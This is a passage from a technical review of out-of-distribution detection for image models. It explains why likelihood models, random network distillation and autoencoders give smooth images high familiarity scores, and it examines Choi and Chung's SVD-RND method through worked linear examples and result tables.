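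Kamoi and Kobayashi traced another error to the latent distribution. A flow whose latent distribution is a single-peaked Gaussian has to stretch one peak over separate clusters of data, which leaves bridges of high density between them. In a two-dimensional test with two clusters, points in the gap had an average log-likelihood of −4.87, not far below the −3.25 of the real data. With a two-peaked latent distribution, the gap's average fell to −40.11.

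When Glow was trained on the trousers and sneakers in FashionMNIST and tested on handwritten digits, changing from one peak to two raised the digits' average negative log-likelihood from 1,372 to 2,680, making them much less likely. But one-peak models trained on only trousers or only sneakers still gave the digits too high a likelihood. Bridges between the two kinds of clothing cannot explain that result, so the clusters explain only part of the inversion.

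*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) gives stronger evidence of a bias in the networks. Models with different architectures and training methods ranked images in much the same order, from simple to complex, even after training on a single image. One image contains hardly any information about the distribution of photographs, so most of that ranking must come from how the networks generalise.

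But a better fit does not reliably improve detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) trained flows of various sizes on CelebA's faces and tested how well they detected CIFAR-10 images as out-of-distribution. The worst-fitting models detected poorly, but among the rest, models that gave test faces a higher likelihood did not consistently have a higher AUROC. The paper also argues that typicality has much the same flaws as density.

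Even in one dimension, the correct density is not always the best detector. Suppose familiar and unfamiliar values follow Gaussians with variance 1, the familiar ones with mean 0 and the unfamiliar ones with mean 1. The correct density of the familiar values contains no information about where the unfamiliar ones lie, so scoring by it flags low values as readily as high ones and gives an AUROC of 0.64. A model with its mean wrongly placed far to the left flags only high values and reaches 0.76.

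*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) explains why models never generate the simple images to which they assign high density. Around such an image, the model's distribution spreads in only a few directions and is very thin in the others. The thinness makes the density high, but the region holds little probability. The evidence for this explanation is partly indirect. A detector that uses both the density and the number of directions works much better than one that uses density alone. The explanation is compatible with both sides of the dispute over whether the models' densities are accurate, because a model could have this geometry either way. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) also found that a modified typicality test worked well with existing models, and concluded that failures of the likelihood test do not prove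 the models are miscalibrated.

The inversion rarely appears in tables of ordinary measurements, according to *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026). One possible reason is that the effect is easy to miss when there are few columns. Under the Gaussian model, zeroing five columns of a ten-column table raises the log-density by 2.5 nats on average, but the gap between two random rows has a standard deviation of about 2.7. For a small colour image, the corresponding increase is 768 nats and the standard deviation is 48.

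### Two meanings of "shortcut"

The preference for blurred images could be called a shortcut, the usual term for a network's reliance on an easy cue instead of the intended one. This could mean that the model relies on coarse content, such as the general layout of a picture, and ignores the rest. It could also mean that every detail, familiar or not, lowers the score, so an image with fewer details scores higher.

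The second meaning fits the experiments with likelihood models much better. A model that relied only on coarse content would give a photograph and its mildly blurred copy nearly the same score, and a little added grain would hardly change it. In the experiments, however, blurring or simplifying an image raised its likelihood, and adding noise lowered it.

The likelihood also depends on coarse content, but this makes up a small part of the total. A picture reduced to 8 × 8 pixels still shows its general layout, yet it has only 192 colour values, one sixteenth of the 3,072 in the full image. If an unfamiliar subject doubled the variance of the 192 coarsest coefficients in the Gaussian illustration, the log-density would fall by 96 nats, whereas blurring away the finer half of the image would raise it by 768 nats.

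## Why distillation and reconstruction errors fall on smooth images

Random network distillation (RND) and autoencoders both learn the strong, coarse patterns in their training images well and the faint, fine ones badly. Much of the error on a new image comes from the fine patterns, so the error, and with it the score, falls when an image loses detail. The argument about density and volume cannot explain this for RND, because RND does not estimate a density.

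### RND with linear networks

A model with linear networks illustrates this, though real detectors are more complicated. Suppose the target and the predictor each multiply the pixel values by a list of weights and add up the results, so that $g(x) = a \cdot x$ and $f(x) = b \cdot x$. The copying error then depends only on the difference $v = b - a$. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, training on half the mean squared error changes this difference at the rate

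$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -Cv, \qquad C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^{\top}.$$

The matrix $C$ has a set of perpendicular directions, each of which is a pattern the size of the image. Its eigenvalue in direction $k$, $\lambda_k$, is the average squared strength of that pattern in the training images, or the training data's energy in that direction. The equation separates along these directions, and each part of the difference shrinks at its own rate:

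$$v_k(t) = e^{-\lambda_k t}\, v_k(0).$$

If a new image has coefficient $c_k$ in direction $k$, the predictor's error on it is the sum of $e^{-\lambda_k t} v_k(0)\, c_k$ over all directions. Squaring this sum and averaging over random starting weights, which are independent and have equal variance, removes the cross terms:

$$\mathbb{E}[u(x)] \propto \sum_k e^{-2\lambda_k t}\, c_k^2 .$$

Take three patterns, a coarse one with $\lambda = 1$, a medium one with 0.1 and a fine one with 0.01, and a new image with the typical energy in each, so that $c_k^2 = \lambda_k$. The fine pattern holds only 0.9% of the image's energy, but its share of the score grows as training proceeds:

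| Training time $t$ | Score of the image | Score without the fine pattern | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 1.10 | −0.9% |
| 10 | 0.0217 | 0.0135 | −38% |
| 100 | 0.00135 | 0.0000000002 | almost −100% |

By $t = 10$ the predictor matches the target's response to the coarse pattern almost perfectly, but it has learned very little of the response to the fine pattern. Deleting the fine pattern from the image therefore removes a source of error.

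Adding random noise, by contrast, raises the expected score at $t = 10$. Noise with an average energy of 0.01 in each of the three directions raises it by 44%, although the noise has only 2.7% of the image's energy. Lowering the contrast reduces the score, as blur does, and halving every coefficient cuts it to a quarter. But lower contrast alone can't account for the effect of blur in this model, because the blurred image still scores 37% below the original after it is scaled back to the original norm.

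The high-energy patterns in photographs are mostly coarse. Wang and Pehlevan (2025) note in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* that the eigenvalues of natural images fall off as a power law, and that for faces the leading patterns capture coarse variations in shape while the last ones capture fine texture.

The linear detector works only if training stops early. A set of 50,000 varied training images, each with 3,072 pixel values, would have some energy in every direction of pixel space, so the predictor would eventually match the target on every possible image. Real networks are nonlinear and need not match the target everywhere.

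### Infinitely wide networks and ensembles

Zanger and colleagues analyse RND with nonlinear networks in the limit of infinite width. Training then still follows linear equations, but the similarity between two images is no longer $x \cdot x'$. The neural tangent kernel, $\Theta(x, x')$, takes its place and measures how far a training step on image $x'$ moves the output for image $x$. If $\varepsilon_0$ is the difference between predictor and target before training, and $X$ is the set of training images, their solution for gradient flow gives

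$$\varepsilon_t(x) = \varepsilon_0(x) - \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\left(I - e^{-t\,\Theta(X,X)}\right)\varepsilon_0(X).$$

Setting $\Theta(x,x') = x \cdot x'$ gives the linear illustration, apart from the scale of $t$. The first layer of a wide network has a kernel proportional to $x \cdot x'$, plus a constant, and the later layers transform this kernel.

Their theorem concerns predictors trained to convergence. If the predictor and the target share one architecture, then

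$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon_\infty(x)^2\right] = \operatorname{Var}\left[f_\infty(x)\right],$$

where the right-hand side is the variance, or disagreement, of a deep ensemble. The factor of one half is there because the RND error combines two independent random networks, the predictor and the target, and each contributes the same variance. (One corollary in the paper prints the equation without the half, but its proof divides by two and the later theorem includes the factor.) For a network with $K$ outputs, half the average squared error has the same distribution as the sample variance of an ensemble of $K+1$ networks. In a small numerical test with ten training points, the mismatch between the two quantities shrank as the networks became wider.

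The theorem does not cover blur, so its consequences for smooth images are inferences. One is that the score depends on the image's norm. In a network with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, and no constant bias terms, halving every pixel value halves the output. The ensemble's variance, and therefore the RND score, then falls to a quarter of its original value, and an all-zero image gets a score of zero. Bias terms would weaken this effect.

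The errors may also fall because smooth images have less fine detail. Networks trained on the same images agree where those images determine the answer and disagree elsewhere. If the training images constrain the response to faint texture least, the networks will disagree less on a smooth image, which has little of that texture. This happens in the linear model, but nobody has proved it for photographs and a deep network's kernel.

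Under the theorem, a fully converged predictor makes no error on its training images, so blurring one of them cannot lower the image's score. The drop can therefore occur only on new images or with a predictor that has not fully converged. Choi and Chung measured it on test images after training for a fixed number of epochs with a declining learning rate, so their result is compatible with either explanation.

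### Spectral bias

Neural networks tend to learn low-frequency functions before high-frequency ones, which *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) named spectral bias. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proved that training separates along the eigenfunctions of the neural tangent kernel, and that each eigenfunction's eigenvalue sets how fast the network learns along it. When inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, the network learns slowly varying functions first. A review, *Spectral methods* (2026), notes that this kernel explanation has support for some architectures.

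*On the Spectral Bias of Convolutional Neural Tangent and Gaussian Process Kernels* (2022) shows that convolutional networks are also biased towards low-frequency functions. As the paper notes, frequency here describes a function over the space of all images, so a high-frequency function gives very different outputs for similar images. This is different from the frequencies within a single image, so the result does not imply that networks learn coarse image content before fine content.

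A function can respond only to the finest detail in an image and still vary smoothly over image space. One example is a function that multiplies the image by a fine checkerboard and sums the result. It is linear in the pixel values, so it varies about as smoothly as a function can. A linear predictor learns it slowly because photographs contain very little of the checkerboard pattern. In the RND illustration, the delay comes from how little energy the training data has in fine detail, and doesn't require a preference for low-frequency functions.

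The two kinds of frequency are partly related. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) measured spectral bias in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers and found it sensitive to the low frequencies that dominate natural images. An RND predictor has a different task from a classifier, so this finding may not apply to it.

Wang and Pehlevan's work bears more directly on the order in which a network learns image patterns. They solved the equations for training linear denoisers, which remove noise from images as a diffusion model does. The time to learn a pattern was roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the pattern's variance, so a pattern with a tenth of the variance took about ten times as long. The same relationship held in experiments with a deep, nonlinear, fully connected network.

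By contrast, in convolutional U-Nets, a standard design for diffusion models, many patterns emerged quickly and at almost the same time. Wang and Pehlevan attribute this to local convolution, in which each unit takes input from only a small patch of the image. Sharing weights across positions is not enough to explain it, because in their theory sharing speeds up learning but does not remove the bias towards strong patterns.

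This is a serious problem for a literal reading of the linear account, because Choi and Chung's predictor and target are both convolutional, so the predictor may not learn coarse patterns long before fine ones. However, the result does not refute the account, since denoising an image is a different task from copying a random network.

### Reconstruction error

For a linear autoencoder, the parallel is exact. As Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, explain, a well-trained linear autoencoder with a code of $d$ numbers keeps the $d$ strongest directions in the training data. It reproduces anything made only of those directions perfectly and loses the rest. With pixel values measured from the average training image, and directions numbered from strongest to weakest, its score is

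$$u(x) = \sum_{k>d} c_k^2 .$$

The Gaussian density, linear RND and the linear autoencoder therefore all score an image by a weighted sum of its squared coefficients, and they differ only in the weights. For the three-pattern image, with an autoencoder that keeps two directions:

| Detector | Weight on coarse | Weight on medium | Weight on fine | Change when the fine pattern goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
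| Gaussian density (the part that depends on the image) | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | −33% |
| Linear RND at $t = 10$ | 0.000000002 | 0.135 | 0.819 | −38% |
| Linear autoencoder | 0 | 0 | 1 | −100% |

No weight is negative, so deleting one of these patterns cannot raise the score, and the image with every coefficient at zero gets the lowest possible score. In all three detectors, the fine pattern has the largest weight because it varies least in the training data.

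Unlike the RND score, the autoencoder's score does not depend on how strong a pattern is in the directions the autoencoder keeps. An image can therefore lie arbitrarily far from the training data and still have zero error, as Bouman and Heskes prove. Magnifying the medium pattern a hundred times would leave the autoencoder's score unchanged but multiply the pattern's contribution to the RND score by ten thousand.

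Nonlinear autoencoders discard fine detail for a related reason, which also explains why VAEs tend to produce blurry pictures. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, points out that a standard VAE decoder treats the image as its own output $\mu(z)$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, which gives

$$\log p(x \mid z) = \text{constant} - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\|x - \mu(z)\|^2 .$$

Maximising this likelihood means minimising squared error. When the code $z$ does not determine the exact texture, the output that minimises expected squared error is the average of the possible textures, which is smooth.

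Plumerault, Le Borgne and Hudelot (2020), in *Controlling Generative Models with Continuous Factors of Variations*, worked this out for a single frequency. Suppose a ripple in the image has magnitude $r$, and the code has no room for its phase, which fixes where the bright and dark bands fall. If the network draws a ripple of magnitude $\hat r$ at a random phase, the expected squared error is

$$\hat r^2 + r^2 .$$

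Drawing the ripple at its correct strength gives an average squared error of $2r^2$, while leaving it out gives only $r^2$. Training therefore pushes the drawn strength $\hat r$ towards zero. The original setting was a search for the code that best reproduces a given image, but the arithmetic applies to any squared reconstruction error.

Once the network leaves the ripple out, the remaining error at that frequency is $r^2$, the energy of the image's own texture. A blurred image has less of this energy, so the network reconstructs it more accurately. This can happen even if the detector's output isn't especially blurry. Shirvani credits the VQ-VAE with sharper reconstructions than an ordinary VAE, yet Choi and Chung got a lower loss on blurred images with a VQ-VAE.

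According to *Neural Image Compression* (2023), if an autoencoder is trained with a small penalty on how sharply its output responds to its input, its reconstruction error is approximately proportional to $\|\nabla \log p(x)\|$, the steepness of the log-density at the image. A Gaussian density is flat at its peak, and removing detail moves an image toward that peak, where the slope of the log-density is gentler. In the three-pattern example, removing the fine pattern cuts the squared slope from 111 to 11.

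### Simple images in trained autoencoders

The same bias also appears in particle physics. *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics* (2021) used images of jets, which are sprays of particles from collisions. An autoencoder trained on ordinary jets had a much larger error on images with more non-zero pixels. Jets from top quarks have more non-zero pixels on average, so the bias helps a detector find them among ordinary jets.

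When training used top-quark jets instead, the autoencoder reconstructed them better, but the bias remained because it had also learned to reproduce the simpler ordinary jets. The same one-way failure occurs when a detector trained on images of animals and vehicles accepts images of house numbers. The paper suggests that the main cause may be the autoencoder's limited ability to reconstruct complex images, which fits the account here.

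Bouman and Heskes also tested a nonlinear convolutional autoencoder. They trained it on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s with a code of two numbers, and decoded a code that lay away from those of the training images. The picture resembled no particular digit, yet its reconstruction error was 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-reconstructed training image. When they trained on 0s and 1s, a picture that mixed the two digits had an error of 0.022, compared with 1.61 for the best-reconstructed training image.

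These failures depended on the random seed and the choice of digits, and some disappeared in one epoch of training and returned in the next. The pictures also came from the autoencoder's decoder, which biases the test towards images the autoencoder can reproduce. The test shows that Bouman and Heskes' detector could accept strange images, but not that smoothness was the reason. *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (2021) traces such failures to the smoothness of the encoder and decoder as functions, and adds that the training objective does not penalise good reconstruction of outliers.

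### Checking the linear account against RND's scores

Choi and Chung's SVD blurring removes each image's own weakest patterns, which need not be the weakest in the training data as a whole. Truncation can then even add energy in a weak direction. Suppose an image has a coefficient of 3.03 in a strong direction and zero in a weak one, and its own two singular patterns have the coefficients

$$(3,\ 0.3) \quad\text{and}\quad (0.03,\ -0.3).$$

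These are perpendicular, and the second is weaker. Dropping the second leaves $(3, 0.3)$, so the weak coefficient rises from zero to 0.3. A detector that has learned only the strong direction therefore gives the blurred image a higher score. This probably seldom happens with photographs, because their strongest patterns tend to be smooth, but blurring is no longer guaranteed to lower the score.

The noise test allows a rough check on whether the norm alone could be responsible. Noise at 20% of an image's norm adds 4% to its squared norm, so a score proportional to the squared norm would rise by 4%. The mean RND score rose by 14.3%. The score's percentage rise was 3.3 times that of the squared norm at 15% noise, 2.9 times at 10%, and only 1.2 times at 5%, though all of these figures are the lowest of 20 runs. For the norm alone to explain the 14.3% rise, the score would have to grow as roughly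 the seventh power of the norm.

In the linear account, the excess arises because noise spreads its energy over all directions, including those that photographs rarely use and the predictor has learned badly. Noise therefore produces more error than the same energy in typical image content. The ratio is about 16 in the three-pattern example, so the difference in error between well-learned and badly learned directions seems to be much smaller in Choi and Chung's detector than in the example.

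Adding coarse patterns to some test images and fine patterns of the same norm to others would test the account more sharply. At $t = 10$ in the illustration, adding an energy of 0.01 to the coarse pattern leaves the score almost unchanged, while adding it to the fine pattern raises the score by 38%. A detector sensitive only to the norm would respond equally to both.

The other experiment would filter the training photographs so that fine patterns carried the most energy and coarse ones the least. If the detector mainly learns the patterns with the most energy, it should then score fine detail as familiar, and a blurred copy rescaled to the original's norm should score as more novel than the original. If the blurred copy still scored as less novel, the cause would more likely lie in the convolutional networks themselves.

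## Training a detector against blurred copies: SVD-RND

Random network distillation (RND) scores blurred images as familiar because its predictor copies the target well on them. Choi and Chung's method, SVD-RND, addresses this directly by training the predictor to produce a different output for images that have lost their detail. SVD-RND got some of its best results where RND had failed worst, but how much it improves on RND depends heavily on which unfamiliar images it is tested on and how strongly the training copies are blurred.

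### One predictor and several targets

Training has four steps:

1. Make one or more blurred sets by removing the $K_i$ smallest singular values from each colour channel of every training image. The number of blurred sets is $b$.
2. Create a target network $g_0$ with random weights for the original images, and a separate random target $g_i$ for each blurred set.
3. Train a single predictor $f$ to match $g_0$ on the originals and $g_i$ on blurred set $i$. The targets never change.
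4. Discard the blurred sets and their targets.

The predictor minimises

$$\sum_{x \in D} \lVert f(x)-g_0(x)\rVert^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{b}\,\sum_{x \in D_{K_i}} \lVert f(x)-g_i(x)\rVert^2 ,$$

where $D$ is the original training set and $D_{K_i}$ is its blurred version. The uncertainty score of a new image is its distance from the first target alone, $\lVert f(x)-g_0(x)\rVert^2$, so scoring an image takes no more work than it does in plain RND. Nobody tells the predictor whether an image is an original or a copy, and it has to work this out from the pixels to know which target to match.

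Choi and Chung kept the number of weight updates about equal across methods. Plain RND trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. With one blurred set, SVD-RND trained for 50 epochs on twice as many images, so it saw each original half as many times.

### Why a smooth image moves towards the wrong target

The effect on the score follows from the squared error. For images that resemble $x$, let $w_0(x)$ be the share of training examples that are originals and $w_i(x)$ the share that come from blurred set $i$. These shares add up to 1. The output that minimises the squared error is then the weighted average of the targets,

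$$f(x)=\sum_{i=0}^{b} w_i(x)\,g_i(x),$$

and with one blurred set the score becomes

$$u(x)=w_1(x)^2\,\lVert g_1(x)-g_0(x)\rVert^2 .$$

Suppose the squared distance between the two targets is 1. A sharp photograph of a dog, with $w_1=0.05$, scores 0.0025. A smooth image of a house number that the predictor treats much like a blurred copy, with $w_1=0.9$, scores 0.81, which is 324 times as high. SVD-RND therefore behaves like a classifier that separates sharp images from blurred ones, and its score is scaled by the distance between the two random networks.

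The training objective does not guarantee this result for house numbers, which appear in neither training set. A truncated photograph has exactly four patterns per channel when $K=28$, and an unedited image practically never does. A perfect predictor could use that difference to identify the copies and treat every other image, including house numbers, as an original. The method works only if the network instead learns to detect smoothness more generally, in naturally plain photographs as well as truncated ones.

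According to the formula, an unfamiliar image as detailed as the training photographs has a small $w_1$ and stays near $g_0$, so the detector can recognize it as unfamiliar only from the ordinary copying error of plain RND. Training on blurred negatives should therefore help most with smooth unfamiliar images and much less with detailed ones.

Choi and Chung give two reasons to expect a broader benefit. RND already gives higher scores to images with added noise, so blurred copies add a kind of change that it detected poorly. Distinguishing an image from its low-rank copy should also force the predictor to learn the detail specific to its training data.

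The measurements for detectors trained on CIFAR-10 fit the narrower prediction fairly well. SVD-RND's average score was higher than plain RND's by 150% on CIFAR-10's own test images, 1,516% on LSUN scenes, 2,102% on TinyImageNet pictures and 38,400% on SVHN house numbers. Relative to the CIFAR-10 images, scores therefore rose about 6-fold for LSUN, 9-fold for TinyImageNet and 154-fold for SVHN. The rises for LSUN and TinyImageNet are still larger than the prediction requires, although a minority of very smooth pictures in each collection could have pulled up the average.

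### Results on the twelve pairs

The table gives the TNR at 95% TPR, which is the share of unfamiliar images the detector rejects when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. The detectors in the Gaussian, cosine and SVD blurring columns and the rotation column all use the same training scheme, each with a different kind of altered copy.

| Trained on | OOD images | Plain RND | Gaussian | Cosine | SVD | Rotation |
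|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.008 | 0.474 | 0.899 | 0.969 | 0.235 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.762 | 0.803 | 0.797 | 0.956 | 0.246 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.736 | 0.739 | 0.748 | 0.952 | 0.308 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.001 | 0.982 | 0.929 | 0.991 | 0.711 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.264 | 0.104 | 0.926 | 0.669 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.003 | 0.321 | 0.169 | 0.911 | 0.688 |
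| LSUN | SVHN | 0.012 | 0.986 | 0.971 | 0.995 | 0.341 |
| LSUN | CIFAR-10 | 0.034 | 0.176 | 0.117 | 0.621 | 0.278 |
| LSUN | CIFAR-100 | 0.075 | 0.266 | 0.213 | 0.614 | 0.334 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.067 | 0.994 | 0.989 | 0.999 | 0.950 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.231 | 0.455 | 0.491 | 0.897 | 0.937 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-100 | 0.253 | 0.526 | 0.587 | 0.897 | 0.945 |

SVD-RND rejects nearly all the house-number images whatever its training set, whereas plain RND accepts almost all of them. The looser idea of smoothness does carry over from the blurred copies to other images. SVD-RND performs worst when trained on LSUN, where it accepts 38% of CIFAR-10 photographs, though every other method in the table does worse on that pair.

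Two of the pairs run in both directions, and they show that SVD-RND has learned more than a fixed preference for detail. If a detector ranked images by one property that did not depend on its training data, its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet and its AUROC for TinyImageNet against CIFAR-10 would add up to exactly 1, because every pair it got right in one direction it would get wrong in the other. The sums from Choi and Chung's full results are:

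| Pair, both directions added | Plain RND | Cosine | Gaussian | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet | 1.107 | 1.242 | 1.420 | 1.951 |
| CIFAR-10 and LSUN | 1.371 | 1.456 | 1.490 | 1.780 |

A perfect detector would score 2. Plain RND ranks CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet in nearly the same order whichever one it trained on, while SVD-RND ranks the one it trained on as more familiar.

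Differences in resizing could account for some of this. Choi and Chung write that they resized every collection to 32 × 32 pixels, but their released code for the CIFAR-10 experiments comes with instructions to download the resized LSUN and TinyImageNet images distributed by Liang, Li and Srikant. These appear to be the files in which Tack and colleagues found artificial noise from faulty resizing. If so, the figures of 0.956 and 0.952 partly measure how well the detector picks up that noise. Plain RND would benefit from the noise too, but SVD-RND may benefit more, since it must respond to faint detail to tell originals from copies. The house-number results for the CIFAR-10 detector don't have this problem.

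SVD-RND also needs less training data than plain RND. When Choi and Chung cut the CIFAR-10 training set to 10,000 images, 20% of its full size, SVD-RND's performance at detecting LSUN and TinyImageNet images held steady, while plain RND's declined.

### The kind and strength of blur

SVD blurring has a higher TNR than the cosine transform or a Gaussian kernel on all twelve pairs, but the three methods were not compared on equal terms. For CIFAR-10 and CelebA, Choi and Chung searched SVD settings that remove 18 to 28 of a channel's 32 singular values, which leaves 240 to 700 independent numbers per channel. Their cosine settings kept only 4 to 28 of a channel's 1,024 weights.

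The gap was wider for TinyImageNet and LSUN, where training used two blurred sets. The milder SVD set removed only 8 to 14 singular values, leaving 828 to 960 independent numbers, while the mildest cosine setting kept 52 weights. This could explain why the TinyImageNet detector trained with cosine blurring rejects 93% of house numbers but only 10% of CIFAR-10 photographs. CIFAR-10 photographs contain far more detail than a picture built from 52 waves, so the predictor is unlikely to match them to the blurred set's target. A fair test of the transforms would compare copies that have lost the same amount of detail.

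The Gaussian kernel's low score of 0.474 against house numbers is also specific to training on CIFAR-10. On the other three training sets, the detector trained with Gaussian blurring rejects at least 98% of house-number images. Its AUROC is slightly higher than with SVD blurring on TinyImageNet (0.993 against 0.983) and LSUN (0.993 against 0.986). Using SVD instead of Gaussian blurring matters mostly for unfamiliar images that are not especially smooth.

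Blur can also be too weak. When Choi and Chung removed only 5, 10 or 15 singular values from CIFAR-10 images, the predictor failed to separate the originals from the copies. If the predictor can barely tell the two apart, $w_1$ in the weighted average might be 0.45 for an original and 0.55 for a copy. Their scores are then 0.2025 and 0.3025, so the copy's score is only about 1.5 times the original's, instead of hundreds of times.

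The milder setting for TinyImageNet falls in the same range and evidently didn't cause the same harm. TinyImageNet images are scaled down from 64 × 64 pixels, so their weakest patterns may hold more visible detail than CIFAR-10's. Training on the second, more heavily blurred set also gives some protection, since it keeps the predictor's output on smooth images far from $g_0$'s even if the predictor confuses the mildly blurred copies with the originals.

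### Rotated copies

Rotation does poorly on CIFAR-10 but very well on CelebA, where it rejects 93.7% of CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 89.7% for SVD-RND. This is likely because CelebA's faces are nearly all upright, so rotated faces differ clearly from the originals.

Training against both blurred and rotated copies raised the figure to 99.3% for CIFAR-10 and 99.4% for CIFAR-100. Combining blurring with vertical shifts gave 98.2% for both. Choi and Chung report these combinations only for detectors trained on CelebA, where rotation and shifting already worked well on their own. When the training set was CIFAR-10, using rotated copies lowered the rejection rate for LSUN from plain RND's 76% to 25%, and a combined detector might show some of the same drop.

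The rotation results also bear on why blurred negatives work. Choi and Chung used three rotated versions of each image, presumably turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. These rotations only rearrange the pixels of a square image and leave its singular values unchanged, so a rotated copy has the same effective rank, contrast and norm as its original. Yet training with rotated copies as negatives raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.211 to 0.853 under the CIFAR-10 detector, and from 0.079 to 0.845 under the TinyImageNet one. Negatives can therefore correct most of the inversion without being simpler than the training images.

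The weighted average suggests how, because a predictor trained on upright and turned animals has not learned which way up a house number belongs, so its output may be a mixture of the four targets and far from $g_0$. Negatives would then help partly by forcing the predictor to recognise some property of its own training images, no matter which. Blurring still works better against house numbers, since the CIFAR-10 detector rejects 97% of them when trained with blurred negatives and only 24% with rotated ones.

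### Tuning on the test collections

The results in the main table assume some knowledge of the OOD images, because Choi and Chung set aside the first 1,000 images of each OOD test set to choose the blur strength. They tuned settings for several rival methods in the same way, including the size of the shifts and two parameters of the autoencoder-based GPND, so SVD-RND was not the only method with this advantage. Plain RND had no comparable setting to tune.

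The main concern with picking the best of eight settings is that it uses information about how smooth the unfamiliar images are, which a real user would not have in advance. Sampling luck matters less. If a detector truly rejects 95% of some collection, its measured rate on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so picking the best of eight would inflate the result only slightly. Choi and Chung also illustrate separate best settings for SVHN and for TinyImageNet, which suggests that the CIFAR-10 row of their results may combine detectors tuned to different unfamiliar datasets, whereas a deployed system would have to use the same detector for all of them.

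The main results are averages over two random seeds. Stability across seeds is important when settings are tuned as in Choi and Chung, because a setting that wins by chance on one seed would not keep its lead on others.

 For CIFAR-10 they repeated the comparison of blur strengths with four seeds, and the 95% confidence intervals were narrow at the best settings.

### Setting the blur by effective rank

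Choi and Chung answer the objection about tuning with a rule that uses only the training images. It relies on the logarithm of the effective rank, which is the entropy, in bits, of an image's normalised singular values. If the training set's average is $\text{LER}_{\text{train}}$, the target for blurred set $i$ is

$$\text{LER}_i=\left(0.5+0.5\times\frac{i-1}{b}\right)\text{LER}_{\text{train}} .$$

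For each target log effective rank, one removes the number of singular values that brings the blurred set's average closest to the target. This spaces the blur levels evenly, starting at half the original log effective rank.

Suppose the training images average 4 bits, an effective rank of 16. With four blurred sets, the targets are 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5 bits, or effective ranks of 4, 5.7, 8 and 11.3. With three sets, they are 2, 2.67 and 3.33 bits, so the least blurred copies have an effective rank of about 10.

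These are the shares of unfamiliar images rejected at 95% TPR:

| Trained on | OOD images | Rule, three sets | Rule, four sets | Tuned blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.944 | 0.941 | 0.969 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.827 | 0.954 | 0.956 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.836 | 0.959 | 0.952 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.999 | 0.954 | 0.991 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.745 | 0.880 | 0.926 |
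| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.701 | 0.842 | 0.911 |

With four sets, the rule nearly matches the tuned detector on CIFAR-10 and falls 4 to 7 points short on TinyImageNet. SVD-RND therefore keeps most of its advantage over plain RND without being tuned on the test collections, which is the best available evidence against the claim that tuning produced the results.

The rule still leaves the number of sets to the user. Going from three sets to four raised the rejection rate by 12 to 14 points on every collection except SVHN, where it fell slightly for one detector and by 4.5 points for the other. This fits the earlier prediction, since the fourth set brings the mildest copies closer to the originals and so should help with more detailed images. But the experiment changed both the number of sets and their strengths, so the effect of each is unclear. Choi and Chung conclude that more sets bring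 the rule closer to the tuned result, but they tested only two values of $b$ and two training sets, and they had already seen how tuned detectors behaved on these collections.

*Dimension reduction techniques for deep novelty detection* (2021), a doctoral thesis that Chung supervised, gives effective rank a larger role. According to its abstract, the thesis uses effective rank as a measure of data complexity to analyse why detectors give unfamiliar images low scores, and SVD-RND resulted from that analysis.

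### What the predictor learns about its training images

To check whether SVD-RND learns more about CIFAR-10 than plain RND does, Choi and Chung froze the trained predictors and used the output of an intermediate layer as input to a new classifier. The classifier then learned to sort CIFAR-10 images into their ten categories. They tried a single linear layer and a deeper classifier with three residual blocks, and averaged the accuracy over three seeds:

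| Frozen features | Classifier | SVD-RND | Plain RND | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15 | Linear | 55.6% | 42.1% | 36.6% |
| Layer 15 | Deeper | 86.3% | 83.8% | 86.6% |
| Layer 27 | Linear | 52.7% | 38.2% | 24.5% |
| Layer 27 | Deeper | 70.3% | 57.2% | 66.4% |

SVD-RND's features are clearly the most useful to a linear classifier. But with the deeper classifier on layer 15, an untrained network's features work just as well, so the classifier's added layers must account for nearly all of the performance. The untrained network's features retain enough information about the image to classify it, and training with SVD-RND puts that information in a form that a simple classifier can use.

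Plain RND's features do worse than random ones whenever the classifier is deep. Learning to copy a random network seems to discard information about what a picture shows, and training against blurred copies prevents much of this loss.

Choi and Chung take these results as evidence that SVD-RND learns knowledge specific to its training distribution. The test does show better features, but features that detect edges and textures would help classify almost any photograph. Repeating the test with a predictor trained on TinyImageNet would show how much of the gain is specific to CIFAR-10.

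Training against blurred copies also changed which images score as most unusual. Among CIFAR-10's own test images, SVD-RND tends to give the highest scores to blurry or barely recognisable ones, so it may reject some in-distribution photographs because they are blurry.

### A second group's results on faces

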